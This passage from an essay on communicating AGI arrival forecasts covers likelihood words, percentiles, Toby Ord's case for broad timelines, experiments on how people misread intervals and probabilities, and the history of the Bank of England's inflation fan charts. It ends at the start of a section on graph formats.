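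Likelihood words can also hide a large revision to a forecast but show a small one, so a newspaper could report only the small one. An earlier example moved ten percentage points of the invented forecast from 2028 and 2029 into the distant future. This cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 54% to 44%, but both figures are "about as likely as not". The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would have to rise by only about two points, from 31% to just over 33%, to change from "unlikely" to "about as likely as not".

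### Whether AGI forecasts need a confidence level

Two forecasters can give AGI the same 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, one after years of work on a detailed model and the other after a few minutes' thought. A separate statement about the evidence would help readers tell these forecasts apart.

The IPCC's rules, though, might not allow AGI forecasters to use likelihood words at all. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to assign a likelihood to an event only if they have high or very high confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only that. Expert agreement on AGI is low, since the expert panel described in the previous section expected it decades later than AI 2027 did. The evidence is arguably limited too, since nobody can test a model of AGI's arrival against earlier arrivals.

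If AGI forecasters followed this rule strictly, readers would get no forecast and would have to invent their own probabilities, a problem Stephen Schneider warned about with climate scenarios. A forecaster who treats probability as a degree of belief can give a number even when the evidence is poor, and can show that it is poor by spreading the probability over more years.

A forecaster's all-things-considered forecast is the final view after allowing for what a model may have missed, so adding a confidence level is partly redundant. A reader who sees "31%, low confidence" and discounts the 31% again counts the forecaster's doubts about the model twice. A confidence level makes more sense beside a model's raw output, where it can show how far the forecaster trusts the result.

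IPCC authors have disagreed about how the two scales relate. Some treat confidence as a substitute for likelihood when they have no numbers. Others use likelihood for a particular study's result and confidence for their judgement of whether that result is true. The guidance for the IPCC's 2007 report encouraged the first reading by giving the confidence levels numbers, such as "about 8 out of 10 chance" for high confidence. If trained authors confuse the two, newspaper readers could easily take "low confidence that AGI will arrive by 2027" to mean that it probably won't.

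A statement about the evidence can still show how easily the probabilities might change, which the probabilities themselves do not. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026, and the biggest reason was METR's report on one company. Readers could not have told from the group's August medians how far a single report might move the forecasts.

The IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement suit this purpose better than its confidence levels, because readers are less likely to mistake them for a probability. The invented forecaster could write, "I give AGI a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The evidence is limited, experts disagree, and one good study could change my estimate considerably."

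## Stating the spread in numbers: ranges, percentiles and chances by a date

A forecaster who replaces "likely" with numbers still has to choose which numbers to give. An arrival distribution has a probability for every year, which is more detail than most listeners want. The table summarizes the invented forecast from the first section in six ways.

| Form | The invented forecast | What the form leaves out |
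|---|---|---|
| Median | An even chance by August 2029 | How widely the forecast is spread |
| 80% interval | An 80% chance of arrival between mid-2026 and mid-2048 | Where most of the probability lies within those 22 years |
| Three percentiles | 25% by August 2027, 50% by August 2029, 75% by August 2034 | How far the earliest and latest quarters extend |
| Five percentiles | The same three, plus 5% by early February 2026 and 95% by an unknown date after 2050, if ever | Little, though five dates are a lot to remember |
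| Chance by a fixed date | 62% by the end of 2030 | How the chance is spread before and after that date |
| Chance in each US presidential term | 44% in the current term, 25% in the next, 12% in the one after, 19% later or never | The timing within each term |

The first four forms fix a chance and give the date that goes with it. The fifth fixes a date and gives the chance.

Very different forecasts can have the same median. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive between July and September 2029 could give the same median as the invented forecaster, who thinks it could take decades.

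The 80% interval shows the width, but readers have to guess how the probability is spread inside it. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) reviews experiments on this. In some, people pictured a bell-shaped spread peaking in the middle of the range. In others they pictured a flat one, including when Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave people ranges for the yearly rainfall of fictitious towns. Both shapes are symmetrical, so either would lead a reader to put the centre of the invented forecast in mid-2037, although the forecaster gives AGI an 81% chance of having arrived by then.

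Giving three percentiles corrects this mistake, because the uneven gaps between them show that the forecast is lopsided. In the invented forecast, the middle date comes two years after the first and five years before the last. But half of the probability lies outside the outer two dates. Five percentiles cover more of it, though the highest may have no date if the forecast includes a chance of "never". The invented forecast has no definite 95th percentile, because it doesn't assign the last 8% of its probability to any dates. The expert panel discussed earlier gave a 20% chance that experts would not agree AGI existed before 2100, so its forecast has no 90th percentile this century.

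Giving the chance of AGI by a fixed date avoids that problem, since a forecaster can do so however much probability they assign to "never". It also suits a listener who already has a date in mind, such as the end of a degree course. But the forecaster can choose the date for effect, because "an 80% chance by the end of 2035" sounds more alarming than "a 31% chance by the end of 2027".

### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

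In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should hold a wide distribution over when advanced AI will arrive and should not reduce it to one year when they talk about it. He starts from the disagreement among experts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

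Ord argues that a person who holds a narrow distribution despite such disagreement must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed colleagues see the matter more clearly. Among equals, a colleague should see it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

Ord then points out that the experts' own distributions are wide. He compares these:

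- In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Kokotajlo's has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.
- Benjamin Todd drew an illustrative distribution for AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reproduced it as close to his own view, with a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work.
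- Epoch AI collected leading estimates for transformative AI in 2023. Every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.
- In the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals running from years to centuries. The forecasts became about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023.

Ord suggests that a simple mixture of the three 2023 forecasts would be a reasonable view. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and a range of 3 to 100 years. It is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress, a more demanding standard than many definitions of AGI. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he still gave 2038 as his median.

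Ord's argument for wide forecasts is strongest against a forecaster who is sure of a particular year. It is weaker for choosing the median, because mixing forecasts cancels their errors only if the errors point in different directions. When Todd scored recent AI forecasts, almost everyone had expected too little progress, so a mixture of those forecasts would also have been too low. A participant in an online discussion of the essay accepted that forecasts should be wide but gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, and wrote that deferring to other experts did not move that date much. Ord and this critic disagree mainly about how much someone who has studied the arguments should defer to people who reached other conclusions.

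Ord considers the 80% interval a decent way to communicate which dates a forecaster finds credible. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when AI as good as top experts will arrive, since it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this is a much better summary than "four years", though he admits that "no idea" understates the information in the distribution.

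A minister who heard only "no idea" would miss much of the information in Kokotajlo's distribution. By Ord's own reading, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. He therefore gave a 63% chance of arrival before the end of the next term, in January 2033.

### Whether listeners can take in two, three or five numbers

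One reader of the essay asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in statistics, which might take an hour. The reader had told people that AI could well arrive between 2030 and 2040, but most seemed to find this too vague to be useful.

Ord replied that he did not yet know the best way. He suggested changing the reader's sentence slightly, to say that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, or five numbers from the 5th percentile to the 95th. American universities publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' admission test scores, and teenagers and their parents seem able to handle them. The reader answered that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people more than two would. They nearly agreed to give only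 the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Nobody in the exchange had tested any of this. The comparison with admission scores is also imperfect. Those percentiles describe thousands of students, so an applicant can picture a quarter of them scoring below the lower number, but there is no such group for AGI.

The two-number compromise can make listeners far too confident if they assume that the range covers nearly everything. For the invented forecast, the range is August 2027 to August 2034, and the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive outside it as inside it. Ord's sentence avoids this problem by attaching a separate judgement to each date. But "can't rule out" is as vague as "may", so numbers would improve it. For the invented forecast, the sentence could give "a 15% chance before 2027 and an 80% chance before 2036".

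### When people take a range for a fact

Readers can mistake even a clearly explained range for a statement of fact, not realising that it expresses uncertainty. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error.

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) describes experiments on weather forecasts. Participants saw best estimates of the daytime high and nighttime low temperatures, each with a range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. In one version, a bracket marked the range, with the best estimate in the middle and a prominent key explaining each number. The researchers then asked participants for the most likely high and low.

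When a bracket showed the range, 36% of participants mistook the top for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. This misreading also affected their decisions, such as whether to issue a freeze warning.

The researchers tried to fix the graphic. They used broken lines and blurred ends, turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast and added a line to show the real difference between day and night. None of this helped much. They also replaced the range with the best estimate followed by a plus-or-minus sign and a number, but people still made the error, even though they now had to add and subtract to make it.

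When Savelli and Joslyn put the same information into plain text, 94% of participants identified the right temperatures. People made decisions as well with the text as with the graphics, and those given the interval in either form made better decisions than those given only a single temperature.

Joslyn and Savelli describe a related experiment in which people made fewer of these errors after their first attempt at using the forecast, but hearing the key read aloud beforehand did not help. Readers of weather forecasts get plenty of practice, but most people will see an AGI forecast only occasionally and never use it to answer a question, so they may not get past the first attempt.

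A reader could mistake the forecast "AGI: 2026 to 2048" for a statement that the first AGI will appear in 2026 and will have spread through the economy by 2048. The temperature experiments, in which people confused a forecast's uncertainty with the difference between day and night, suggest that people make this kind of mistake when they already expect some other information in the same form. People are used to seeing two years mark the start and end of something.

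A single percentage can cause the same trouble. In one survey, most German respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. In another experiment, fewer people made this mistake when the forecast gave both chances, 70% for rain and 30% for no rain. An AGI forecaster can easily do the same by writing "a 62% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and a 38% chance that it doesn't".

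### When people take a chance for an amount

Election forecasts offer the best evidence on how people read a large probability. A candidate's chance of winning differs from their expected share of the vote, and a small lead in votes can mean a large chance of winning. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% when the typical error is two percentage points. The candidate loses only if the result is more than two points, or one typical error, below the forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is 16%, so the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

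In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the favoured candidate's expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. All then estimated both quantities. The table shows the average answers from people who saw only one number, for a race in which a 55% vote share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

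| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide and were also more certain about who would win. Some had confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost exactly that number as the vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers.

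The election analyst Nate Silver objected that the experiment showed the opposite of its published conclusion. He said that people who read "87%" were underconfident, because they put the chance at about 70%. Gelman wrote that he could find no evidence for this in the paper, but the last column of the table supports Silver on that point. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both sides could be right, since people may lower the probability in their heads and still imagine that it means a big win.

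In work that became *High Chances and Close Margins*, the psychologist Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen found that people who saw a probability overestimated the favourite's lead, while people who saw an expected margin underestimated the favourite's chances, so neither format alone gave an accurate picture. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* gives a basketball example in which the same forecast could be expressed as an 84% chance of winning or an expected lead of ten points. People bet more money on basketball games when they saw the chance instead of the margin.

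The most disputed claim was that forecasts of this kind keep voters at home. Westwood and colleagues ran a game in which 1,171 people could pay a dollar to vote for their team and won or lost two dollars depending on the result. Participation fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's chance of winning was 20 percentage points away from 50%. Urminsky ran four studies with 854 people in total and found no significant effect on whether they said they intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues replied that people give up nothing by saying they will vote, and that 93% of the people in their own survey had said they would. Gelman did not think the evidence settled the question.

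For AGI forecasts, the confusion between a chance and an amount matters more than the effect on turnout. A reader could take "a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2030" to mean that AI will be 62% of the way to human level by then, or able to do 62% of jobs. The results for people who saw both the chance of winning and the vote share suggest that giving the chance together with the quantity it might be mistaken for would partly help. But the remedy is limited, because those people put the chance of winning even closer to 50% than people who saw the chance alone.

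### Where in the window people expect the event

A forecast of "a 62% chance by the end of 2030" covers six years, and readers have to decide for themselves how the chance is spread over them. Researchers in New Zealand have studied how people do this with forecasts of eruptions and earthquakes.

In a national exercise in early 2008, officials rehearsed the days before an eruption in Auckland. One bulletin gave a 25% to 50% probability of an eruption within 24 hours, "increasing to 75-90% within the next 48 hours". Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) report in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* that participants disagreed afterwards about whether a 50% chance was low, or high enough to require immediate action. In an early survey result from the same paper, people appeared to judge an eruption more likely towards the end of the time window.

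In earlier research, people who read a forecast for the next ten years thought an eruption was less likely today than in year ten. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, found the same pattern with windows of less than a week, which matter for evacuations. Scientists and non-scientists did not differ significantly.

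They also compared two wordings. With the long window, people shifted the likelihood less when the forecast read "within the next" instead of "in the next". The wording made no difference with the short windows, though Doyle and colleagues think the short window may have hidden any effect. *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020), a later study of real aftershock forecasts, describes the practical danger that people discount today's risk.

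If the chance of an eruption is the same every year, the first eruption is most likely to come in year one. The same is true of AGI in the first section's model, which assumes a constant yearly chance. For example, a 50% chance of at least one eruption in ten years means a chance of about 6.7% each year. The chance that the first eruption comes in year one is then 6.7%, but the chance that it comes in year ten is only 3.6%. People tend to imagine that this chance rises over the ten years.

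Expecting the event late can be reasonable, for example when rising magma increases the danger from day to day. Some participants may also have taken the question to be about the chance that a volcano has erupted *by* a given year, which is bound to be higher for year ten than for year one.

The first of these exceptions could apply to AGI, because AI improves over time, which may make AGI more likely to arrive in a later year than in the present one. In the invented forecast, the probability for each year rises until 2027 and then falls. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 62%, and half of that comes before the end of 2027. The chance by 2035 is 80%, and about two thirds of that comes before 2030. A reader who hears "80% by 2035" and pictures AGI arriving in 2034 has misunderstood when the forecaster thinks it is most likely to arrive.

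Toby Ord suspects that most people hear a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. That would fit the New Zealand results, since such a listener also focuses on the end of the window. How well those results apply to AGI forecasts is still uncertain. The ten-year window is the closest match, but the invented forecast's 80% interval is more than twice as long. Eruptions also differ from AGI in that they can recur and people who live near a volcano know what one is. The wordings counted forward from the present, while AGI forecasts often name a calendar year, which may draw even more attention to the end.

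On this evidence, "within the next ten years" is slightly safer than "in the next ten years". Both are safer than "in ten years", which can mean ten years from now.

A forecaster can also use several shorter windows, as the Auckland bulletin did, so that readers have less to guess. The bulletin's readers could subtract the first probability from the second to find the chance of an eruption on the second day. But each probability was a range, so the answer was anywhere from 25% to 65%. With a single figure for each window and no subtraction needed, the invented forecast would read "a 31% chance of AGI before 2028, 31% from 2028 to 2030, 18% from 2031 to 2035, and 20% later or never".

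## Fan charts at central banks

In February 1996 the Bank of England started publishing its inflation forecast as a probability distribution, in a format known as a fan chart. It was still doing so almost 30 years later, and few forecasts of this kind have been tested in public for so long. The Bank adopted the fan chart because its readers, like many readers of AGI forecasts, remembered one number and forgot how uncertain it was.

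### The chart before 1996

The Bank of England forecasts inflation because interest rate changes take time to affect prices. From February 1993 it published a chart that showed its forecast for the next two years as a line within a blue shaded area. According to *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998), staff drew the edges of the area above and below the line at a distance equal to the average size of the previous ten years' forecast errors. They expected inflation to fall inside the area just over half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the share is about 57%.

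Readers often took the edges of the shaded area for upper and lower limits, and so ruled out outcomes beyond them that should have occurred about four times in ten. They also gave more attention to small changes in the central line than to the risks around it. Inside the Bank, people spent at least as much time discussing how the line might be wrong as they did adjusting it. The chart showed none of that discussion, because the shaded area was always equally wide above and below the line.

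### How the Bank built a fan chart

A fan chart is a row of probability distributions, one for each quarter of the forecast. For each one the Bank had to choose three things:

- **The most likely inflation rate.** This is the mode, and it gives the central path of the chart.
- **The amount of uncertainty.** Staff started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years and widened or narrowed the distribution if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.
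- **The balance of risks.** This is the gap between the mean and the mode, which shows whether inflation is more likely to be surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

Since 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set British interest rates, has made these choices with advice from staff. To set the balance of risks, the committee considers how its main assumptions could be wrong. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and their members received windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend little of the money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above the assumed amount than below it. Staff estimate how much each alternative assumption would change inflation, multiply the change by the probability the committee gives it, and add up the results. An alternative that raises inflation by one percentage point and has a 40%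 probability puts the mean 0.4 points above the mode.

The Bank then joined two halves of bell curves with different widths, a shape that statisticians call a two-piece normal distribution. Let μ be the mode, let σ set the overall width, and let γ, a number between −1 and 1, set how lopsided the curve is. The height of the curve at an inflation rate *x* is:

- below the mode: C × exp[−(1 − γ)(*x* − μ)² ÷ 2σ²]
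- above the mode: C × exp[−(1 + γ)(*x* − μ)² ÷ 2σ²]

The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 100%:

C = 2 ÷ [√(2πσ²) × (1/√(1 − γ) + 1/√(1 + γ))]

If γ is zero, the two halves match and the result is an ordinary bell curve. If γ is negative, the upper half is wider.

Suppose that the mode is 2.1%, σ is 0.63 percentage points and γ is −0.6. The upper half of the curve is then twice as wide as the lower half, and inflation has a two in three chance of ending up above the mode. The median is 2.42% and the mean 2.50%. (The same mode, median and mean appear in an illustration in the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC’s fan charts*, from 2005.)

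To colour the chart, staff take two points of equal height on the curve, one on each side of the mode, and move them apart until 10% of the probability lies between them. That range becomes the darkest band. They then move the points further out to take in another 10%, which adds a slightly paler band on each side, and continue until the bands cover 90%. In the example, the darkest band runs from 2.04% to 2.23% and the whole fan from about 1.3% to 3.7%. The bands are wider for dates further in the future, which gives the chart its fan shape.

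The last 10% of the probability gets no colour, and in the example two thirds of that 10% lies above the fan. Britton and colleagues list the belief that the fan covers every possibility as a common misconception, so the new chart had not fully stopped readers from treating its edges as limits. The early charts were also conditional on interest rates staying the same throughout the forecast. The Bank later published a version based on the interest rates that financial markets expected.

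### The argument over the mode

In *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999), the economist Kenneth Wallis argued that the Bank was wrong to centre its fan on the mode. He pointed out that the official definition of monetary stability referred to average inflation over a number of years. The mode is lower than that average when the risks are skewed upward. In the example above, a reader who relied on the centre of the fan would expect inflation of 2.1%, but over many such forecasts it would average 2.5%.

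Wallis also argued that choosing the mode makes sense only under an "all-or-nothing" view of errors, in which a miss of 0.1 points is as bad as a miss of five. Hardly anyone who uses an inflation forecast sees errors that way. The median is better for keeping the typical miss small, and the mean is better for someone who especially wants to avoid large misses.

Wallis's alternative chart used central intervals, so its darkest band runs from the 45th to the 55th percentile and contains the median. In the example, that band is 2.32% to 2.52%. The Bank's darkest band ended at 2.23%, so the darkest bands in two charts of the same forecast would not overlap.

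The Bank used the mode for a practical reason. Its policy discussions began with one consistent set of assumptions about how the economy would most probably develop, and the central path showed the inflation that followed from them. Staff could later check the economy against those assumptions. AI 2027 uses a year near its forecasters' mode for a similar reason. Britton and colleagues wrote openly that the central path had little chance of matching the outcome, and the Bank put the mean and median on its website. When Bank staff tested the forecasts in 2005, they used the mean, which the average outcome should match over many forecasts, and so partly conceded Wallis's point.

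### How often inflation landed in the bands

If the bands are right, 30% of outcomes should fall in the central 30% of the fan and half in the central 50%. In 2005 the Bank published this count for forecasts made since February 1998:

| Forecast | Outcomes | In the central 30% | In the central 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 46% | 63% |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 36% | 82% |
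| Economic growth, one year ahead | 25 | 32% | 52% |
| Economic growth, two years ahead | 21 | 24% | 71% |

The one-year-ahead growth forecasts were close to ideal. At two years ahead, far too many outcomes landed near the middle of the fans, so the fans were probably too wide. Several outside economists, including Wallis, had already noticed this.

The Bank of England did not accept that it should have drawn narrower fans. Inflation had become much steadier since the mid-1990s, but staff could not explain why or tell whether the calm would last. They also argued that a risk can be real even if it never materialises. For example, the committee had widened the fans in February 2003 because of the threat of war in Iraq. Later events support their caution. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) says the Bank's errors after the Covid pandemic were large by historical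 standards, and that much of the largest error came from energy price changes after Russia invaded Ukraine and from other global causes.

Growth forecasts for the next few quarters had the opposite fault. Many outcomes were above the 90th percentile, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures. The Bank responded by widening the early part of the growth fan. Forecasters may have to wait years to learn the outcome, even for a quantity that a national statistics office measures.

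Six years of outcomes were also too few to separate skill from luck. Two-year forecasts made three months apart cover mostly the same period, so one surprise can make several consecutive forecasts wrong in the same direction. The 22 inflation outcomes in the table therefore provide far fewer than 22 independent tests.

### Bernanke's review and the retreat from the fan

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended abolishing the fan charts.

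Bernanke's main technical objection was that the committee's adjustments to the width and skew of the fan had little or no basis in data, so the bands looked more exact than they were. The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment were also not properly linked. If the committee decided that inflation had become more uncertain, the other two charts should have changed as well, but keeping them consistent would have taken hundreds of simulations.

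The other objection was that few people looked at the charts. The media rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. Bernanke suggested replacing them with a record of the Bank's past forecast errors, a written discussion of the risks, and alternative scenarios.

These interviews are good evidence that the fan charts reached few people, but they do not show whether people who saw one understood it. The proposed replacement also relies partly on words, and in the experiments on climate reports, people interpreted words such as "likely" very differently.

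The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it did not abolish the fan charts at first. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced in October 2025 that the Bank would keep them "for now", next to a central forecast and, where appropriate, scenarios. The Bank would base the charts' width on past errors alone, and the committee would describe the balance of risks in words. This answered Bernanke's complaint about adjustments made without data, but it also removed from the charts the committee's view of whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the central forecast, which the 1996 design had added.

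The Bank's April 2026 report, published after a conflict with Iran had pushed up energy prices, contained three scenarios and no central forecast. According to Taylor, the Bank had left out its usual central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

Most central banks have not followed. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, examined 25 of them. Its paper *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) found that almost 75% published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. About 45% published scenarios, up from roughly 25% before the pandemic. Norway's central bank compromises by opening its report with single-line forecasts and showing the fan charts near the end, where it discusses past errors, so readers who stop early see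 only the single lines.

### Whether scenarios can do the same job

Taylor defended the fan chart in June 2026, two months after the scenarios-only report. He thought its poor reputation came mostly from what the Bank had put into it, such as a badly specified central forecast or balance of risks. The chart itself showed that the forecast was uncertain, which way the risks leaned and that a single line is fragile. Taylor said that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it. Leaving out the chart can make the forecast seem more precise than it is.

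Taylor considers scenarios useful, but only as an addition to a baseline probability distribution. They cannot supply that distribution themselves, because each describes what would happen under certain assumptions without estimating how likely those assumptions are. The April scenarios, for example, varied the path of energy prices and the strength of second-round effects, meaning the rises in wages and other prices that follow. The table arranges these scenarios by the two assumptions and adds two scenarios that the Bank's report left out.

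| Energy prices | Weakest second-round effects | Central judgement | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the market's expectations | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Severe shock | | | C |

The report contained only A, B and C. Taylor added T, for "traditional", which used the assumptions of a normal central forecast, and M came from a speech by another committee member, Megan Greene. T lay between A and B, so a reader who took the middle published scenario for the Bank's best guess would have been wrong. Taylor credits the economist Charles Goodhart with warning that people do this when the number of scenarios is odd.

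The severe scenario, C, was also much less likely than a reader might assume. Staff set its energy prices at about the 95th percentile of what financial markets implied, which leaves roughly a one in 20 chance of higher prices. Stephen Schneider feared that readers would treat scenarios as equally likely, which would give C a one in three chance. Taylor suggests publishing some guidance on probabilities with the scenarios.

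Scenarios can show why inflation might be high, while a fan chart shows only that it might be, and the reason can matter for policy. The BIS compares two scenarios in which inflation rises, one because households save less than expected and one because productivity grows slowly. Economic growth takes very different paths in the two. Dhami and colleagues add that committee members can use scenarios to explain how their views differ. The BIS also notes that a fan works badly when the future could take one of two distinct courses. In 2020 much depended on whether a Covid vaccine would arrive soon, and a fan centred between the two cases would have been a poor guide to either.

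This last weakness comes from the shape of curve that banks normally use. Britton and colleagues had allowed for a curve with two humps if two distinct outcomes were nearly equally likely. A distribution can therefore represent such a future, but not the reasons for it.

Taylor also argues that nobody can build a scenario without a central case to change. That is a good reason for the Bank to produce a central forecast, but a weaker reason to publish it. A better reason to publish is that households, firms and investors need some idea of the most likely path, and will get it from someone else if the Bank doesn't publish one.

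### Experiments with single numbers and fans

Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, tested whether people pay less attention to a central bank's forecast when it shows uncertainty. Participants in a laboratory economy forecast inflation one and two periods ahead, and their combined expectations affected what happened next. The central bank's single-number forecasts guided those expectations better than forecasts that showed a distribution. Participants who saw a single number disagreed less with each other and were less uncertain.

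That experiment favours the single number, but *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper that Taylor cites, examines what happens after the forecast turns out to be wrong. The researchers collected about 1,600 sets of forecasts from a representative sample of the British public. Each person did the experiment twice, once with a single-number forecast and once with a fan chart, and could earn money for accuracy. The last column of the table shows how many forecasts for the final year were within half a percentage point of the best possible one.

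| Stage | What people had just seen | Close to the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 years of inflation and past forecasts | 65% |
| B | The central bank's forecast for three years | 90% |
| C | Actual inflation in the first year, which differed from the forecast | 65% |
| D | The central bank's updated forecast | 84% |

A single miss undid the whole effect of the central bank's forecast, and the update did not fully restore it.

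At stage B, the inflation expectations of people shown a fan chart were on average 0.03 percentage points further from the central bank's forecast than those of people shown a single number. This difference is tiny, but it agrees with Rholes and Petersen. After a large miss that moved inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up, the fan chart group stayed 0.12 points closer to the forecast than the other group, or 0.25 points closer if the miss was also upward. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, with a small disadvantage at the start and a benefit after a bad surprise.

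Like insurance, a fan chart has a value that depends on how often the bad event it protects against happens. Averaged over every kind of miss in the experiment, the two formats did not differ significantly at stage C, and the fan chart's advantage was no longer statistically significant after the updated forecast.

McMahon and colleagues also measured how uncertain people thought inflation was by asking for a range that would "almost certainly" include the true value. Between 65% and 75% of the ranges were narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the span that held the middle half of past inflation. At stage B, a fan chart covering 90% of the distribution widened people's ranges by about 0.12 points, from an average of roughly one point, while a chart covering 70% had no clear effect. The wider chart made people slightly less overconfident, but most were still far too confident.

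For AGI, this measure of uncertainty matters more than closeness to the central forecast. A central bank wants people to adopt its forecast partly because expecting high inflation can help cause it. An AGI forecaster has no similar reason to want everyone to accept the same median, and may be satisfied if people understand how wide the distribution is. McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, so their results do not settle the argument between Taylor and Bernanke.

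### What changes when the date is uncertain

In an inflation forecast, the dates are fixed and the inflation rate is uncertain, so the Bank can draw a separate distribution for each quarter. In an AGI forecast, the date itself is uncertain, so there is only one distribution, which lies along the time axis, and no central path for a fan to widen around.

The Bank's rule for choosing bands would still work. For the invented forecast in the first section, it would put the darkest 10% within 2027, the most likely year. Wallis's rule would put the darkest 10% between early February 2029 and mid-February 2030. As with inflation, the two bands do not overlap, and a reader who looked only at the darkest part would get a date about two years earlier from the Bank's chart than from Wallis's.

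Choosing the width of the distribution is harder for AGI. The Bank could start from ten years of its own forecast errors, but AGI has never arrived, so AGI forecasters have no comparable record. They must base the width entirely on the kind of judgement that Bernanke criticised, or on a model built from such judgements.

Checking the bands of an AGI forecast is even harder, because AGI will arrive at most once, and even six years of monthly inflation figures were too few for the Bank to check its bands. If AGI arrives outside a forecaster's 80% interval, the interval may have been too narrow, or the forecaster may have been unlucky, since even a perfectly calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five.

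In one test, which can be run before the outcome is known, the Bank's staff looked at how forecasts for the same quarter changed from one report to the next. If a forecaster uses new information well, the last change should not help predict the next one. A long run of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly. The Bank pooled the changes over all the forecast periods and found no such pattern. Researchers could apply the same test to published AGI forecasts, but with some care, because each year without AGI moves the median later even when nothing surprising has happened.

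A forecaster could also draw a true fan chart for something that researchers measure regularly, such as the length of task that AI can complete. Anyone could check its bands against new measurements every few months. To get an AGI forecast from the chart, the forecaster would have to choose the task length that counts as AGI. The share of the distribution above that length at each date would then be the chance that AGI had arrived, provided that AI does not lose abilities it already has. Accurate bands would support the forecast of task lengths, but they could not show that the forecaster had chosen the right length for AGI.

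## Which graphs people read correctly

Fan charts do not suit an event whose date is unknown, but forecasters can graph a distribution of arrival dates in several other ways, most of which researchers have tested on ordinary readers. The tests most relevant to AGI forecasts are about predicted bus arrivals, because they also involve uncertainty about when something will arrive.

The table applies six kinds of graph to the invented forecast from the first section, in which AGI has a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

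| Graph | What it shows | How a reader finds the 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Density curve | A curve that is higher where arrival is more likely | Compare the area before 2028 with the whole area |
| Cumulative curve | The chance of arrival by each date | Read the height at the end of 2027 |
| Interval bar | A line from the 10th to the 90th percentile | Impossible; the chance could be anything from 10% to 90% |
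| Shaded cone | A band that widens around a central path | Impossible; AGI's arrival date has no path |
| Quantile dotplot | Dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability | Count the dots before 2028 |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | One possible date after another | Count how often the date is before 2028 |

### Curves and bars

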